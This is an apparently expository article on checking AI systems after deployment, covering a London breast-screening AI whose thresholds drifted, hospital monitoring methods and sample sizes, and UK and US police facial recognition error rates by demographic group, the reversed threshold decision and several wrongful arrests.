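Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google system in two stages. They first ran it on past mammograms of 115,973 women from five British screening services, using 39 months of follow-up to find cancers that the original readers had missed. The AI detected 54.1% of the cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% compared with 95.2%.

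They then connected it to two services with 12 sites in London, where it read 9,266 new examinations between November 2023 and February 2024 without affecting anyone's care. The researchers had set its thresholds on images from about eight years earlier. After roughly two weeks, they found that the AI had flagged 11.3% of women for more tests at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. If those rates held for all 3,678 women screened under the initial thresholds, the AI would have flagged roughly 260 more women than the first reader. In the workflow the researchers planned, a panel would have reviewed many of these cases before anyone called the women back, so part of the harm would have been extra work for the panel.

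The AI still ranked the images well, with an AUC of 0.98 in both stages. Only the threshold was wrong, and AUC does not depend on the threshold. The researchers reset the threshold, aiming for a recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. The gap in recall rates shrank to 2.0 points at one service but was still 5.3 at the other.

One cause was already present in the older images. The AI recalled 6.3% of 77,840 women imaged on one model of Hologic machine and 10.9% of 4,692 imaged on its newer replacement. Because the newer machine supplied only 6% of the Hologic images, its higher rate barely raised the combined rate, which was about 6.6%. Kelly and colleagues also point to changes in the mix of cases and in the human readers, who had become more reluctant to recall women since 2016.

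### When the images never arrive

A deployed system can also fail because images stop reaching it, even if its accuracy hasn't changed. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 imaging programs that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, built for its own radiologists. Together they run more than 10,000 times a week. One of them, which maps nerve pathways in brain scans, stopped receiving images after somebody changed the text label on the scans, because the routing software was still looking for the old label. Another, which outlines the prostate for radiation treatment, stopped receiving images after a change in the clinic's computer systems.

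Staff noticed because a weekly email listed the number of runs for each program. The total number of runs would not have revealed it, because the nerve-mapping program normally ran about 29 times a week, or 0.3% of all runs.

A third program outlines arteries in the head and neck, and specialists correct the outlines. When it crashed, the specialists had to draw them from scratch, and the median time rose from 19 to 44 minutes. Cook and colleagues do not report whether the delay affected any patient.

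### Four ways to measure

A hospital has four main ways to check how a system performs on its own patients, and each can find problems that the others miss.

| Method | What it can find | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on past local images | Errors by machine, site and patient group, checked against known diagnoses | Anything that has changed since, and how staff react | Collecting images and follow-up records |
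| Silent trial | Wrong thresholds, broken connections and shifted scores on current patients | How staff react, and missed disease until follow-up | Connecting the system and waiting |
| Prospective trial | What happens to patients when staff act on the output | Failures in small groups, and changes after the trial | Many patients, staff and years |
| Monitoring after release | New machines, software updates and changing patients | Missed disease, unless somebody checks a sample | Staff time for as long as the system is in use |

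Testing a system on past images is the cheapest way to start when a hospital already has the diagnoses, but it works poorly for conditions that rarely appear in those images. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) therefore proposes testing a lung-nodule detector while systematically varying the settings of the CT scanner, which builds a three-dimensional picture from X-rays.

In a silent trial, such as the London deployment, the system runs on current patients in the hospital where it is meant to work, but nobody uses its output. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes hospital software that puts every model through a silent trial before clinicians can see its results. The main limit of these trials is that the hospital must wait to learn who was ill. In London, the follow-up was too short to tell which of the AI's extra recalls were false alarms and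 which were cancers that the human readers had missed. In the earlier stage, the AI had picked out a quarter of the cancers that surfaced between screenings, which suggests that some of the extra recalls would have been cancers.

Melissa McCradden, who leads a project on silent trials, wants them to become mandatory, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on AI in clinical use, reports that the methods and terminology of silent trials still vary widely. A rule requiring them would first have to define them.

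Only a prospective trial shows what happens once clinicians see the output, including whether wrong advice misleads them. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* involved 463,094 women and 119 radiologists in Germany, but the radiologists chose when to use the AI, so women were not randomly assigned to it. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports that researchers linked only 2.5% of 1,357 AI devices authorised in the United States to registered prospective trials.

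### How many cases it takes to see a drop

If a hospital knows a system's old rate of success p₀ and wants to notice a change to p₁, it needs about

n = ((1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁))²

cases. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real change. The table applies this to a screening service that finds eight cancers per 1,000 women, about the rate in Kelly and colleagues' data.

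| Change to notice | Cases needed | Women the service must screen |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity falls from 90% to 70% | 24 cancers | 3,000 |
| Sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% | 85 cancers | 11,000 |
| Sensitivity falls from 90% to 85% | 315 cancers | 39,000 |
| Recall rate rises from 5% to 10% | 185 women | 185 |

A service can notice extra recalls within days, but a moderate rise in missed cancers may take years to show. The London team could therefore correct the recall rate after two weeks, but had only 73 cancers to study in the whole trial. Early monitoring also pushes hospitals towards fixing false positives, because raising a threshold lowers the recall rate immediately, before anyone can tell how many more cancers the system misses.

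A service must screen more women when only one condition has changed. If the drop from 90% to 80% affects only a machine that handles a tenth of the women, the service needs 85 cancers from that machine, so it must screen about 106,000 women in total. Real services need to screen even more, because the formula assumes the old rate was steady, and the London rates varied a lot from week to week.

Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points in one group of patients requires 150 to 200 cancers found at screening, which they say would take 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. At the cancer rate in their own data, that many cancers would take about 19,000 to 25,000 examinations. They saw no notable differences between ethnic groups, but the mixed-ethnicity group had only 21 cancers, so they could have missed a considerable difference there.

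### Monitoring after release

Hospitals can shorten the wait by monitoring the images as well as the diagnoses. The Mayo team compares scanner settings and patients' characteristics with those in the development data, and software alerts them when an unfamiliar scanner model appears. They also plot weekly counts on a chart with upper and lower limits based on past variation, and investigate when a count falls outside the limits. These alerts arrive before anyone knows whether the AI model has become less accurate. Some will reflect harmless changes, and the model can also become less accurate without triggering an alert, for instance if doctors change their definition of a disease.

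*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* notes that makers regularly update approved AI mammography products, so a threshold that suited the old version may not suit the new one.

Checking for missed disease is hardest when no radiologist reads the image. For software that reports normal chest X-rays on its own, *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists re-read a random sample of the X-rays it calls normal. The sample has to be large, because finding no mistakes in n X-rays shows with 95% confidence only that the true error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the software misses fewer than one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 X-rays without a miss.

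According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, monitoring in hospitals often consists of informal feedback, occasional audits and adverse event reports, which staff seldom file for medical devices. None of these is likely to reveal a silent failure.

### What developers look for

Developers could find some of these problems before release by asking how the images in use will differ from their own. For *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 people who worked with machine learning at 17 organisations, including hospitals. They asked each one whether an imaginary model that identifies rooms for blind people was ready to use. The model had been trained on bright, professional photographs from the web, but blind people would take the new ones at home with ordinary cameras.

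Only two participants, both highly experienced, raised the problem of a natural shift in the images. Several others dismissed it because they would collect representative training data. Three-quarters of the 14 people with moderate or high experience did not discuss looking for failures that were not already visible until the interviewers prompted them. Most started from the table of the model's existing mistakes, which cannot reveal this problem.

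Participants also disagreed about when to stop. One wanted at least 95% accuracy because blind people's safety was at stake, while others left the choice to whoever had ordered the model. The study covered only eighteen people discussing an invented case, so it cannot show how common these habits are, and practice may have improved since 2023. But the consequences are familiar from medicine. Balayn and colleagues cite skin-cancer classifiers that seemed to work well in development but were inaccurate on dark skin.

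### What regulators ask for

Regulators increasingly expect evidence from actual use. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) reports that guidelines from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices in the United States, emphasise prospective, statistically valid monitoring of real-world performance. It warns that hospitals often check only average performance, and do so sporadically.

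The FDA also lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it may make to a model and how it will make them. *PRIME 2.0* explains that the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application each time. A manufacturer that needed new approval for every adjustment would have a reason to leave a model alone even as distribution shift made it perform worse. *PRIME 2.0* recommends deciding beforehand how large a decline in performance should trigger a change, and repeating all the original tests after each change.

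Article 72 of the EU AI Act covers how providers of high-risk systems monitor them after release, but providers depend on hospitals for much of the information. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* describes American College of Radiology programmes that help hospitals test AI on their own images and track its performance. Without such an arrangement, a manufacturer may never learn that a clinic has bought a new scanner or that someone has renamed a scan.

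## Measuring who bears the errors: police facial recognition

A police force that checks only its average error rate can overlook a group of people on whom the system does badly, just as a hospital can overlook one machine on which its system does badly. When a police face search makes an error, the person harmed is usually a stranger whose photograph was already on file, rather than the officer who ran the search or the person in the picture being searched.

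Police forces across the UK search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), they run around 25,000 face searches a month. An officer starts with a picture of someone unidentified, often a still from a CCTV camera, a phone or a doorbell. Software turns the face into a list of numbers and scores how similar it is to the list for each photograph in the database. It returns the highest-scoring photographs, usually only those above a threshold. A trained operator reviews these and passes any likely match to an investigator.

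### Two rates for one search

A phone that unlocks for its owner's face compares one face with one other. A police search compares one face with millions, and the person in the picture may not be in the database at all. The operator doesn't know beforehand whether they are, so a test has to measure the two situations separately:

true positive identification rate = searches that return the right person ÷ all searches for people who are in the database

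false positive identification rate = searches that return anyone above the threshold ÷ all searches for people who are not in the database

If 100 searches for people in the database return the right person 92 times, the true positive identification rate is 92%. If 100 searches for people not in the database return a stranger three times, the false positive identification rate is 3%. Lowering the similarity threshold for a match raises both rates. With no threshold, the false positive rate is 100%, because every search returns the most similar photograph, even when the person is not in the database.

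When a facial recognition search wrongly returns someone from the database as a candidate, that person can become a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with. The error does not harm the person in the picture, and may even benefit them.

### What the laboratory did

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the Cognitec algorithm that the database uses. The laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, used photographs of 401 volunteers, who were either police cadets under 18 or people from agencies for actors and extras. The volunteers also had custody-style photographs taken. The laboratory built a test database from about 180,000 real custody photographs, known as filler images, split equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and White people.

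In 3,513 searches, the database contained the volunteer's custody-style photograph, so a correct match was possible. In another 3,914, the laboratory left that photograph out, so any candidate above the threshold was a false match. The search images included selfies and snapshots taken indoors and outdoors.

With no threshold, the algorithm put the right person at the top of the list in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The next table gives the results with a threshold. Each of the last four columns gives the false positive identification rate for searches with a picture of someone from that column's group.

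| Threshold | True positive rate, all | False positive rate, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

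At a match threshold of 0.8, searches for Black women who were not in the database returned a stranger about 10% of the time. The rate for Black men was 0.4%, so a comparison by ethnicity alone would have hidden most of the problem. The rate also varied with age, from 5.2% for people in their twenties to 0.1% for those over 41.

The people an algorithm wrongly matches to a picture mostly belong to the same demographic group as the person in it. A high rate of false matches for pictures of Black women therefore means a high risk of misidentification for Black women whose custody photographs are on file.

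Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed every false candidate, but also some true matches. The algorithm still found 97.9% of Asian volunteers, but only 91.3% of White and 86.9% of Black volunteers. A missed match harms a different set of people, such as the victim of the crime, or a missing person's family if the police were trying to identify a body.

The size of the gap between groups also depends on whether it is expressed as a ratio or a difference. When the threshold rose from 0.7 to 0.8, the Black rate went from about four times the White rate to well over a hundred times, while the difference between them shrank from 39 percentage points to 5.5. Judged by the ratio alone, the higher threshold made the algorithm much less fair, even though it lowered the rate in every group.

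The ratio is also uncertain because the 0.04% rate for White subjects corresponds to roughly one search out of about 1,600. The rate for Black women is more reliable, but it comes from 60 volunteers and could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%. Each volunteer appears in about ten searches, so one woman who closely resembles someone in the filler images could account for several false candidates.

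Small numbers matter because the laboratory counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. At a threshold of 0.85, it judged the differences in false positives too small to be significant, even though the rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for White people. With 40 volunteers instead of 401, it would find very few systems unfair.

### From rates to people

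Nobody has published the share of police searches that have no true match, so this rough calculation is only illustrative. If the share were 30%, 7,500 of the 25,000 searches a month would be for people who are not in the database. If the White rate for a threshold of 0.8 applied to all 7,500, 3 would return a false candidate, compared with 300 at the Asian rate and about 410 at the Black rate.

Real searches involve a mixture of people. The laboratory gives arrest figures for England and Wales from around 2021, in which 69% of those arrested were White men, 7% were Asian men and 1% were Black women. If searches followed the same pattern, about 41 of the 7,500 would return a false candidate. Around 29 of those would be searches for Asian men, and seven or eight would be searches for Black women. Black women would still face the highest rate, but most of the strangers wrongly put forward would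 be Asian men, because police search for far more of them. (The rate for Asian men is itself uncertain enough that the 29 could be anything from about 5 to 50.)

All of these numbers are probably too low, because the real database is about a hundred times larger than the one in the test, and every extra photograph is another chance of a lookalike. In a 2026 test of a different system, the laboratory used a simple rule for adjusting a small false positive rate:

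FPIR(c × N, T) ≈ c × FPIR(N, T)

Here FPIR is the false positive identification rate, N is the number of photographs in the database, T is the threshold and c is how many times larger the new database is. For the White rate, the rule gives about 4% instead of 0.04%. It can't be applied to the Asian and Black rates, because the results would exceed 100%.

The real database also doesn't contain equal numbers of photographs from each group. If its photographs followed the arrest figures, it would hold about six times as many of Black women as the test did, and over 400 times as many of White men. The risk of a false candidate should therefore rise most for White men. The real gap between groups may be narrower than in the laboratory, and the rate of false candidates higher for everyone.

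Database size also weakens the common argument that facial recognition has a very low false positive rate. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (Cuellar, To and Mehrotra, 2025) compares a rate of 0.0001% for facial recognition with 0.1% for fingerprint comparison. The facial recognition rate comes from tests that compare two faces at a time. At that rate, one error in a million comparisons, a search through 19 million photographs would return about 19 false matches.

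### The threshold that went up and came down

Police chiefs knew about the unequal error rates more than a year before the public did. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) draws on internal documents of the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces. The laboratory's findings reached police chiefs in September 2024, and the council ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit", and the council reversed the change the following month.

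The exact dates are uncertain. According to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which summarises a police inspectorate's report of November 2026, the council told chief constables about the higher threshold in November 2024 and lowered it again later that month. Either way, the higher threshold lasted only weeks.

The council acknowledged in its documents that the higher setting significantly reduced the bias. The Home Office published the laboratory's results in December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the problem only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

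Neither the Home Office nor the council will disclose the current threshold, but the published results strongly suggest that it is about 0.8 or lower, where false candidates become common and the gaps between groups widen. The Home Office says that at the operational setting the algorithm finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database, which corresponds to a threshold in that range in the laboratory's table.

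### Why the police lost so much more than the laboratory

In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 removed about 7% of true matches, whereas the police lost three-quarters of their possible matches when they raised theirs. The police may have used different thresholds, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a difference.

One explanation is image quality. The volunteers' faces were in focus, with their eyes open and about 200 pixels apart, and the photographers retook any picture with motion blur. Police searches often start with a small, blurred face filmed from above. If even true matches score low with such pictures, a higher threshold will remove many of them.

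The other explanation is that many of the 56% were false candidates, which is plausible in a database of 19 million photographs. The police figures fit both explanations, as two hypothetical sets of 100 searches show.

| Out of 100 searches | Mostly true matches lost | Mostly false candidates removed |
|---|---|---|
| People who are in the database | 80 | 15 |
| Right person returned, old threshold | 56 | 15 |
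| Only strangers returned, old threshold | 0 | 41 |
| Right person returned, higher threshold | 14 | 14 |
| Only strangers returned, higher threshold | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column, police regained 42 genuine leads through the reversal. In the right-hand column, they regained one, along with 41 searches that pointed only to innocent people. The decision looks reasonable in the first case and very hard to defend in the second. The actual result was probably a mixture of the two, since inspectors found that the higher threshold had reduced both false positives and successful matches, according to Biometric Update.

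It also matters what the police counted as a possible match. If they counted only candidates that a trained operator had already accepted, fewer of the lost matches were of the wrong person. Forces may not all count the same thing. Police Scotland searches the same national database, yet Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that only 2% of its 4,006 face searches in 2023–24 returned a potential match. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner (2025) records that 3,813 of those searches went to the national database and the rest to a database of child abuse images. Poor custody photographs were part of the reason for the low rate, but they seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between 2% and 56%.

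The police could settle the question with searches they have already run. They would repeat a month's searches at both thresholds and select those that return a candidate only at the lower one. There would be about 10,500 of these if 56% of searches still return a candidate at the lower threshold and 14% at the higher. An investigator would then check a random sample against evidence unrelated to faces, such as fingerprints, DNA or a solid alibi. About 385 checked cases would give the share of true matches to within five percentage points. Comparing groups would take about 385 cases from each, and collecting enough for Black women might take several months of searches.

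Many of the cases will never be solved, so investigators could not check every candidate. A second method avoids this by starting with solved cases in which the police identified the culprit without facial recognition. Each CCTV image is searched against the database twice, once with the culprit's custody photographs and once without them. This applies the laboratory's design to real images and the full database, and it would measure both rates directly. Solved cases may have clearer footage than unsolved ones, so the results would probably still slightly overstate the system's accuracy.

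### What blur does to a face search

Cuellar and colleagues tested the effect of image quality by generating artificial faces and degrading the images. They varied contrast, brightness, motion blur, head angle and resolution, one at a time. In each round, they searched a database of 167 faces with 167 degraded images, about half of which had a true match in the database. They repeated this 256 times with an openly available algorithm and a fixed threshold.

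Blur and low resolution caused the most missed matches. False positives were most common when pictures were close to their original quality. They mostly declined as damage increased, although low contrast and excessive brightness could also produce many. The researchers attribute the decline to damage lowering the scores of lookalikes as well as true matches.

Error rates were generally highest for Black women. As image quality fell, the gaps between groups narrowed for false positives but widened for missed matches.

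This supports the idea that a higher threshold made the police miss genuine matches, because a blurred picture of the right person scores lower. It also means that if a force lowers the threshold to make up for bad footage, its searches with clear pictures will return more false matches. In this experiment, false matches were most likely when the picture was sharp, which may be when operators are least suspicious of a match.

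The experiment can't establish an error rate for police facial recognition, because a database of 167 faces has very few close lookalikes, the faces were artificial, and another program estimated each one's race and sex. The researchers also forced the software to process pictures in which it could not detect a face, and a police system might reject such pictures.

### Per face, per alert and per group

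Live facial recognition has much lower error rates. A camera in a public place scans passers-by and compares them with a watchlist, usually of people wanted by the police or courts. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, the Metropolitan Police's system in London raised 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were correct. The false positive rate was 0.0003%, which implies that the cameras scanned about 3.3 million faces.

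| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is a passer-by to set off a false alert? | 10 false alerts ÷ 3.3 million faces | 1 in 330,000 |
| How likely is an alert to be false? | 10 false alerts ÷ 2,077 alerts | 1 in 208 |
| Is the risk the same for Black and White passers-by? | False alerts in each group ÷ faces scanned in each group | Requires a count of passers-by by group |

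A shopper deciding whether to worry about the cameras needs the rate per face, while an officer about to stop somebody needs the rate per alert. Neither rate shows whether the errors are spread evenly across groups, and ten false alerts are too few to judge that with much confidence. If two groups of equal size faced the same risk, ten false alerts would still split seven to three or more unevenly about a third of the time.

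The share of alerts that are false depends heavily on how many of the people scanned are on the watchlist. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape* reports that police scanned 61,394 faces in four operations in Southampton and had 20 confirmed alerts. If their system had a false alert rate as low as 1 in 5,700 faces scanned, it would still have raised about 11 false alerts, more than a third of all its alerts.

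The rate of 1 in 5,700 comes from the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), which tested another company's system on footage of the same volunteers walking past cameras in London. That rate was for a watchlist of 18,000 people, and the same scaling rule as before gives 1 in 57,000 for a watchlist of 1,800. The system recognised 89% of the volunteers on the watchlist, ranging from 84% at Oxford Street on one day to 93% at Piccadilly Circus on another. This spread was slightly wider than the one between ethnic groups.

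The laboratory judged the system equitable at a threshold of 55. Even with a watchlist of 180,000, only three volunteers set off false alerts at that threshold, and none was White. Three people are too few to show whether the groups differ. At a threshold of 50, the differences between groups were statistically significant, and the worst-affected group had a false alert rate above 1 in 1,000, the limit that national police guidance suggests for most situations.

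Essex Police had one false match in 383,000 scans with software from the same company, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*. That rate is several times lower than the laboratory's figure for the smaller watchlist. Essex may have used a stricter setting or a shorter watchlist, or some false matches may have gone unnoticed. The force paused its use of the technology in March 2026 over concerns about accuracy and bias, then revised its procedures and said it was confident operations could resume.

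The same distinctions apply to searches of the national database. At the laboratory's rates for 0.8, if 70% of the people pictured are in the database, about 2% of searches with a picture of a Black person that return somebody return only strangers. If only 10% are in the database, that share rises to a third with the same algorithm, while for White people it is still below half a percent. An operator who has learned from experience that candidates are nearly always right may therefore have learned it mainly from White faces.

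### A new algorithm, an inspection and a planned law

The Home Office has chosen a replacement from Idemia, and the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested it on the same photographs. At any threshold between 3052 and 3981 on the algorithm's scale, the algorithm found every volunteer who was in the database and returned no false matches.

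A perfect score means that the test was too easy to show any differences between groups, so the laboratory also tried thresholds outside that range. At a low threshold, where 5% of searches without a true match returned a stranger, only the differences between age groups were significant. This is an improvement, because the old algorithm had large ethnic gaps even when its overall false positive rate was about half as high. At a very high threshold, which makes matches harder, the new algorithm was still uneven, finding 97.4% of Asian, 95.2% of White and 92.5% of Black volunteers.

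Police pictures will be harder to match than the volunteers' photographs. Biometric Update's *Idemia PS face biometrics score high accuracy at scale* reports tests of a newer Idemia algorithm by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The algorithm missed 0.05% of people when the search used a mugshot, 4.74% with a photograph from a kiosk, and 7.50% with a side view. If true matches from CCTV stills score below 3052, the police will face the same pressure to lower the threshold as in 2024.

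The Home Office expected the new algorithm to be in use during 2026 but now plans to make it available to forces in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. In the meantime, it has told the data protection regulator that it is dealing with the unequal error rates through extra training, reporting and equality assessments, none of which changes the candidates the software returns.

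The government also asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to find out whether the bias had affected anyone. In its November 2026 report, HMICFRS made 16 recommendations but could not establish with certainty whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. However, one force had already told a man arrested that January that the bias might have contributed to his arrest.

Poor records are part of the reason. Each force is supposed to audit 1% of its searches. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* gives the results for the 43 forces in England and Wales. Two audited the required number and ten audited more, but 22 sent incomplete information or none. Seven had not appointed an auditor, and the other two had auditors without access to the database. Inspectors also found custody photographs that the police should have deleted but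 could still search, so some people risk a false match only because nobody removed their picture.

Ministers now plan a law on police facial recognition and a regulator with the power to halt its use. Forces would have to show, through independent testing, that their systems do not discriminate by age, sex or race. Idemia's algorithm has already passed such a test, which used clear photographs and a database of 180,000 photographs. To protect the people in the police database, the law would have to require tests that use CCTV stills, all 19 million photographs and the same threshold as the police.

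## What professionals do with a wrong output: investigators and clinicians

In the UK, a face search should lead to an arrest only after a trained operator and an investigator have both reviewed the result. Hospitals also expect a radiologist to read scans that software has marked. If these people always caught wrong outputs, a system's errors would waste time but rarely harm anyone. Recent arrests show some of the ways these reviews fail, and experiments give a rough idea of how often.

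### The arrest of Angela Lipps

In spring 2025, a woman used a fake US Army identity card to take thousands of dollars from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police charged Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee. She sued the city and a detective in September 2026. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) summarises her complaint. No court has ruled on it.

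Fargo's police had no facial recognition software. Police in neighbouring West Fargo, who were investigating a similar fraud, used a program from Clearview AI, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. They searched with the photograph on the fake card, and the program returned a picture from Lipps's social media as a possible lead.

The search therefore used the face on the card, which was not necessarily the face of the woman at the bank. Fargo's police chief at the time, Dave Zibolski, said in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) that his detectives had "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had also searched with the surveillance pictures. FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case* reports that the charging documents went further and stated that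 the software had identified Lipps as the suspect in the surveillance videos.

It isn't publicly clear whether the card showed a lookalike or Lipps herself. If the forger copied her photograph from the web, the software made no error, and an accuracy test would have counted the search as a success even though the police arrested the wrong woman.

According to the complaint, the woman in the videos differed from Lipps in build, facial features and tattoos. No witness from the banks identified Lipps, and no record placed her in North Dakota, about 1,200 miles from her home. Her bank records showed she was in Tennessee at the time of the thefts.

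West Fargo's police had the same lead but did not act on it. The complaint alleges that one of their investigators considered Lipps and declined to seek a warrant, according to FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*. The department told MPR News that it lacked the evidence to charge anyone. Its staff had run the search, so they presumably knew which picture they had used, but that information seems not to have reached Fargo's police.

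Officers arrested Lipps in July 2025 while she was babysitting a neighbour's children. She spent several months in a Tennessee jail, where she also had to resolve alleged probation violations from an unrelated case, so the match may not have caused all of her detention. At the end of October, officers took her to North Dakota, where she could not pay a $100,000 bond. Prosecutors dropped the charges after she and her lawyer produced the bank records, and she left jail on Christmas Eve, more than five months after her arrest. By then, according to the complaint, she had lost her home, her car and other belongings.

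The city and the detective deny that he presented the match as a positive identification or stopped investigating after receiving it. They say investigators combined the search with other methods, but admit the department had no written policy on facial recognition and gave no in-house training, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. Any other methods they used did not include the check that ended the prosecution. The city wants the court to dismiss the case permanently, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

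The Fargo Police Department has since adopted a policy, *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), under which results are only leads and officers should submit all images of an incident. Searching with the surveillance pictures as well could have shown that they did not lead to the woman on the card.

### A "93% match" in Florida

Robert Dillon's case began with a very poor picture. In November 2023, a man tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach with him. In the *First Amended Complaint* (2026), Dillon's lawyers, who include the American Civil Liberties Union, describe what they allege happened next.

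An officer used his phone to photograph the surveillance footage on a computer screen. The suspect's face was blurred, partly in shadow and turned to one side. A sergeant in another department ran the photographs through a facial recognition program and told the investigator, Scott O'Connell, that they were a "93% match" for Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away. The sergeant allegedly did not mention how many other candidates the program had returned or how they had scored.

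A score of 93% does not mean a 93% chance that the two pictures show the same person. Florida's shared police face database held over 38.5 million images in 2022. If one in a million strangers' images scored as high as Dillon's, a search of that database would return about 38 of them. Even if the culprit was also in the database and scored just as high, each candidate would have roughly a 1 in 39 chance, or 2.5%, of being the culprit.

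O'Connell then gathered evidence that should have made him doubt the match. The complaint alleges that he left most of it out of his request for a warrant.

| Evidence | What it suggested | What O'Connell allegedly did |
|---|---|---|
| The restaurant manager called the suspect a regular customer | Someone who lived nearby | Left it out |
| Licence plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county | Dillon was probably elsewhere | Left it out |
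| Dillon said by phone that he had never visited the city and had a scar from his hairline to his nose | A detail to compare with the footage | Left it out |
| The suspect had apparently ordered online | Records might name him | Never requested them |
| The manager picked Dillon from six photographs | Dillon was the suspect | Included it |

Psychologists call this pattern confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favor evidence for what one already believes. Dillon recalls O'Connell saying twice on the phone that he was convinced it was Dillon. A judge signed the warrant in August 2024, and a deputy arrested Dillon at home in front of his wife. He spent a night in jail, and prosecutors dropped the case within weeks.

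The department already had a written rule that search results were only leads, but according to the complaint, it did not specify what officers had to check before seeking a warrant. The sheriff's office that runs the statewide database told ABC News (*Man sues law enforcement*, 2026) that its training was clear, that results are never "matches", and that only an officer who arrests someone on that basis is liable. The training may well have been clear, but the judge did not receive the warning and read "93% match" in the warrant request.

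### Why a witness can repeat the software's error

The manager was "100%" sure that she recognised Dillon. A witness normally adds independent evidence, but adds much less when a face search has chosen the suspect. The search returns the people in the database who look most like the culprit, and the police then ask the witness which photograph looks most like the culprit.

Suppose a witness picks the culprit from a line-up of six photographs 60% of the time when he is in it, and picks somebody 48% of the time when he is not. If an innocent suspect resembles the culprit no more than the other five do, she would pick him 8% of the time, so she is 7.5 times as likely to pick a guilty suspect as an innocent one. But if a face search selected the innocent suspect because he looks like the culprit, she might pick him 40% of the time. She would then be only 1.5 times as likely to pick a guilty suspect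 as an innocent one.

If the chance of guilt based on the other evidence were 10%, the witness's pick would raise it to 45% in the first case but only to 14% in the second. The witness is equally confident in both cases, and a judge could not tell from her statement which case it was.

The problem is worst when police choose the other five photographs for their resemblance to the suspect, as the ACLU alleges they did here. Choosing people who fit the witness's original description would help, but the suspect would probably still look the most like the culprit. The complaint alleges that witnesses chose the wrong person from such line-ups in more than half of the known American wrongful arrests that followed a face search. An innocent person's resemblance to the culprit does not affect phone location data, bank records or fingerprints.

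### When an officer does compare the faces

In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton over a burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that a search of the national database had matched him with CCTV footage. Choudhury, who has a beard, says the man in the footage was clean-shaven and looked about ten years younger. He offered evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton on the day of the crime, but the police held him for nearly ten hours.

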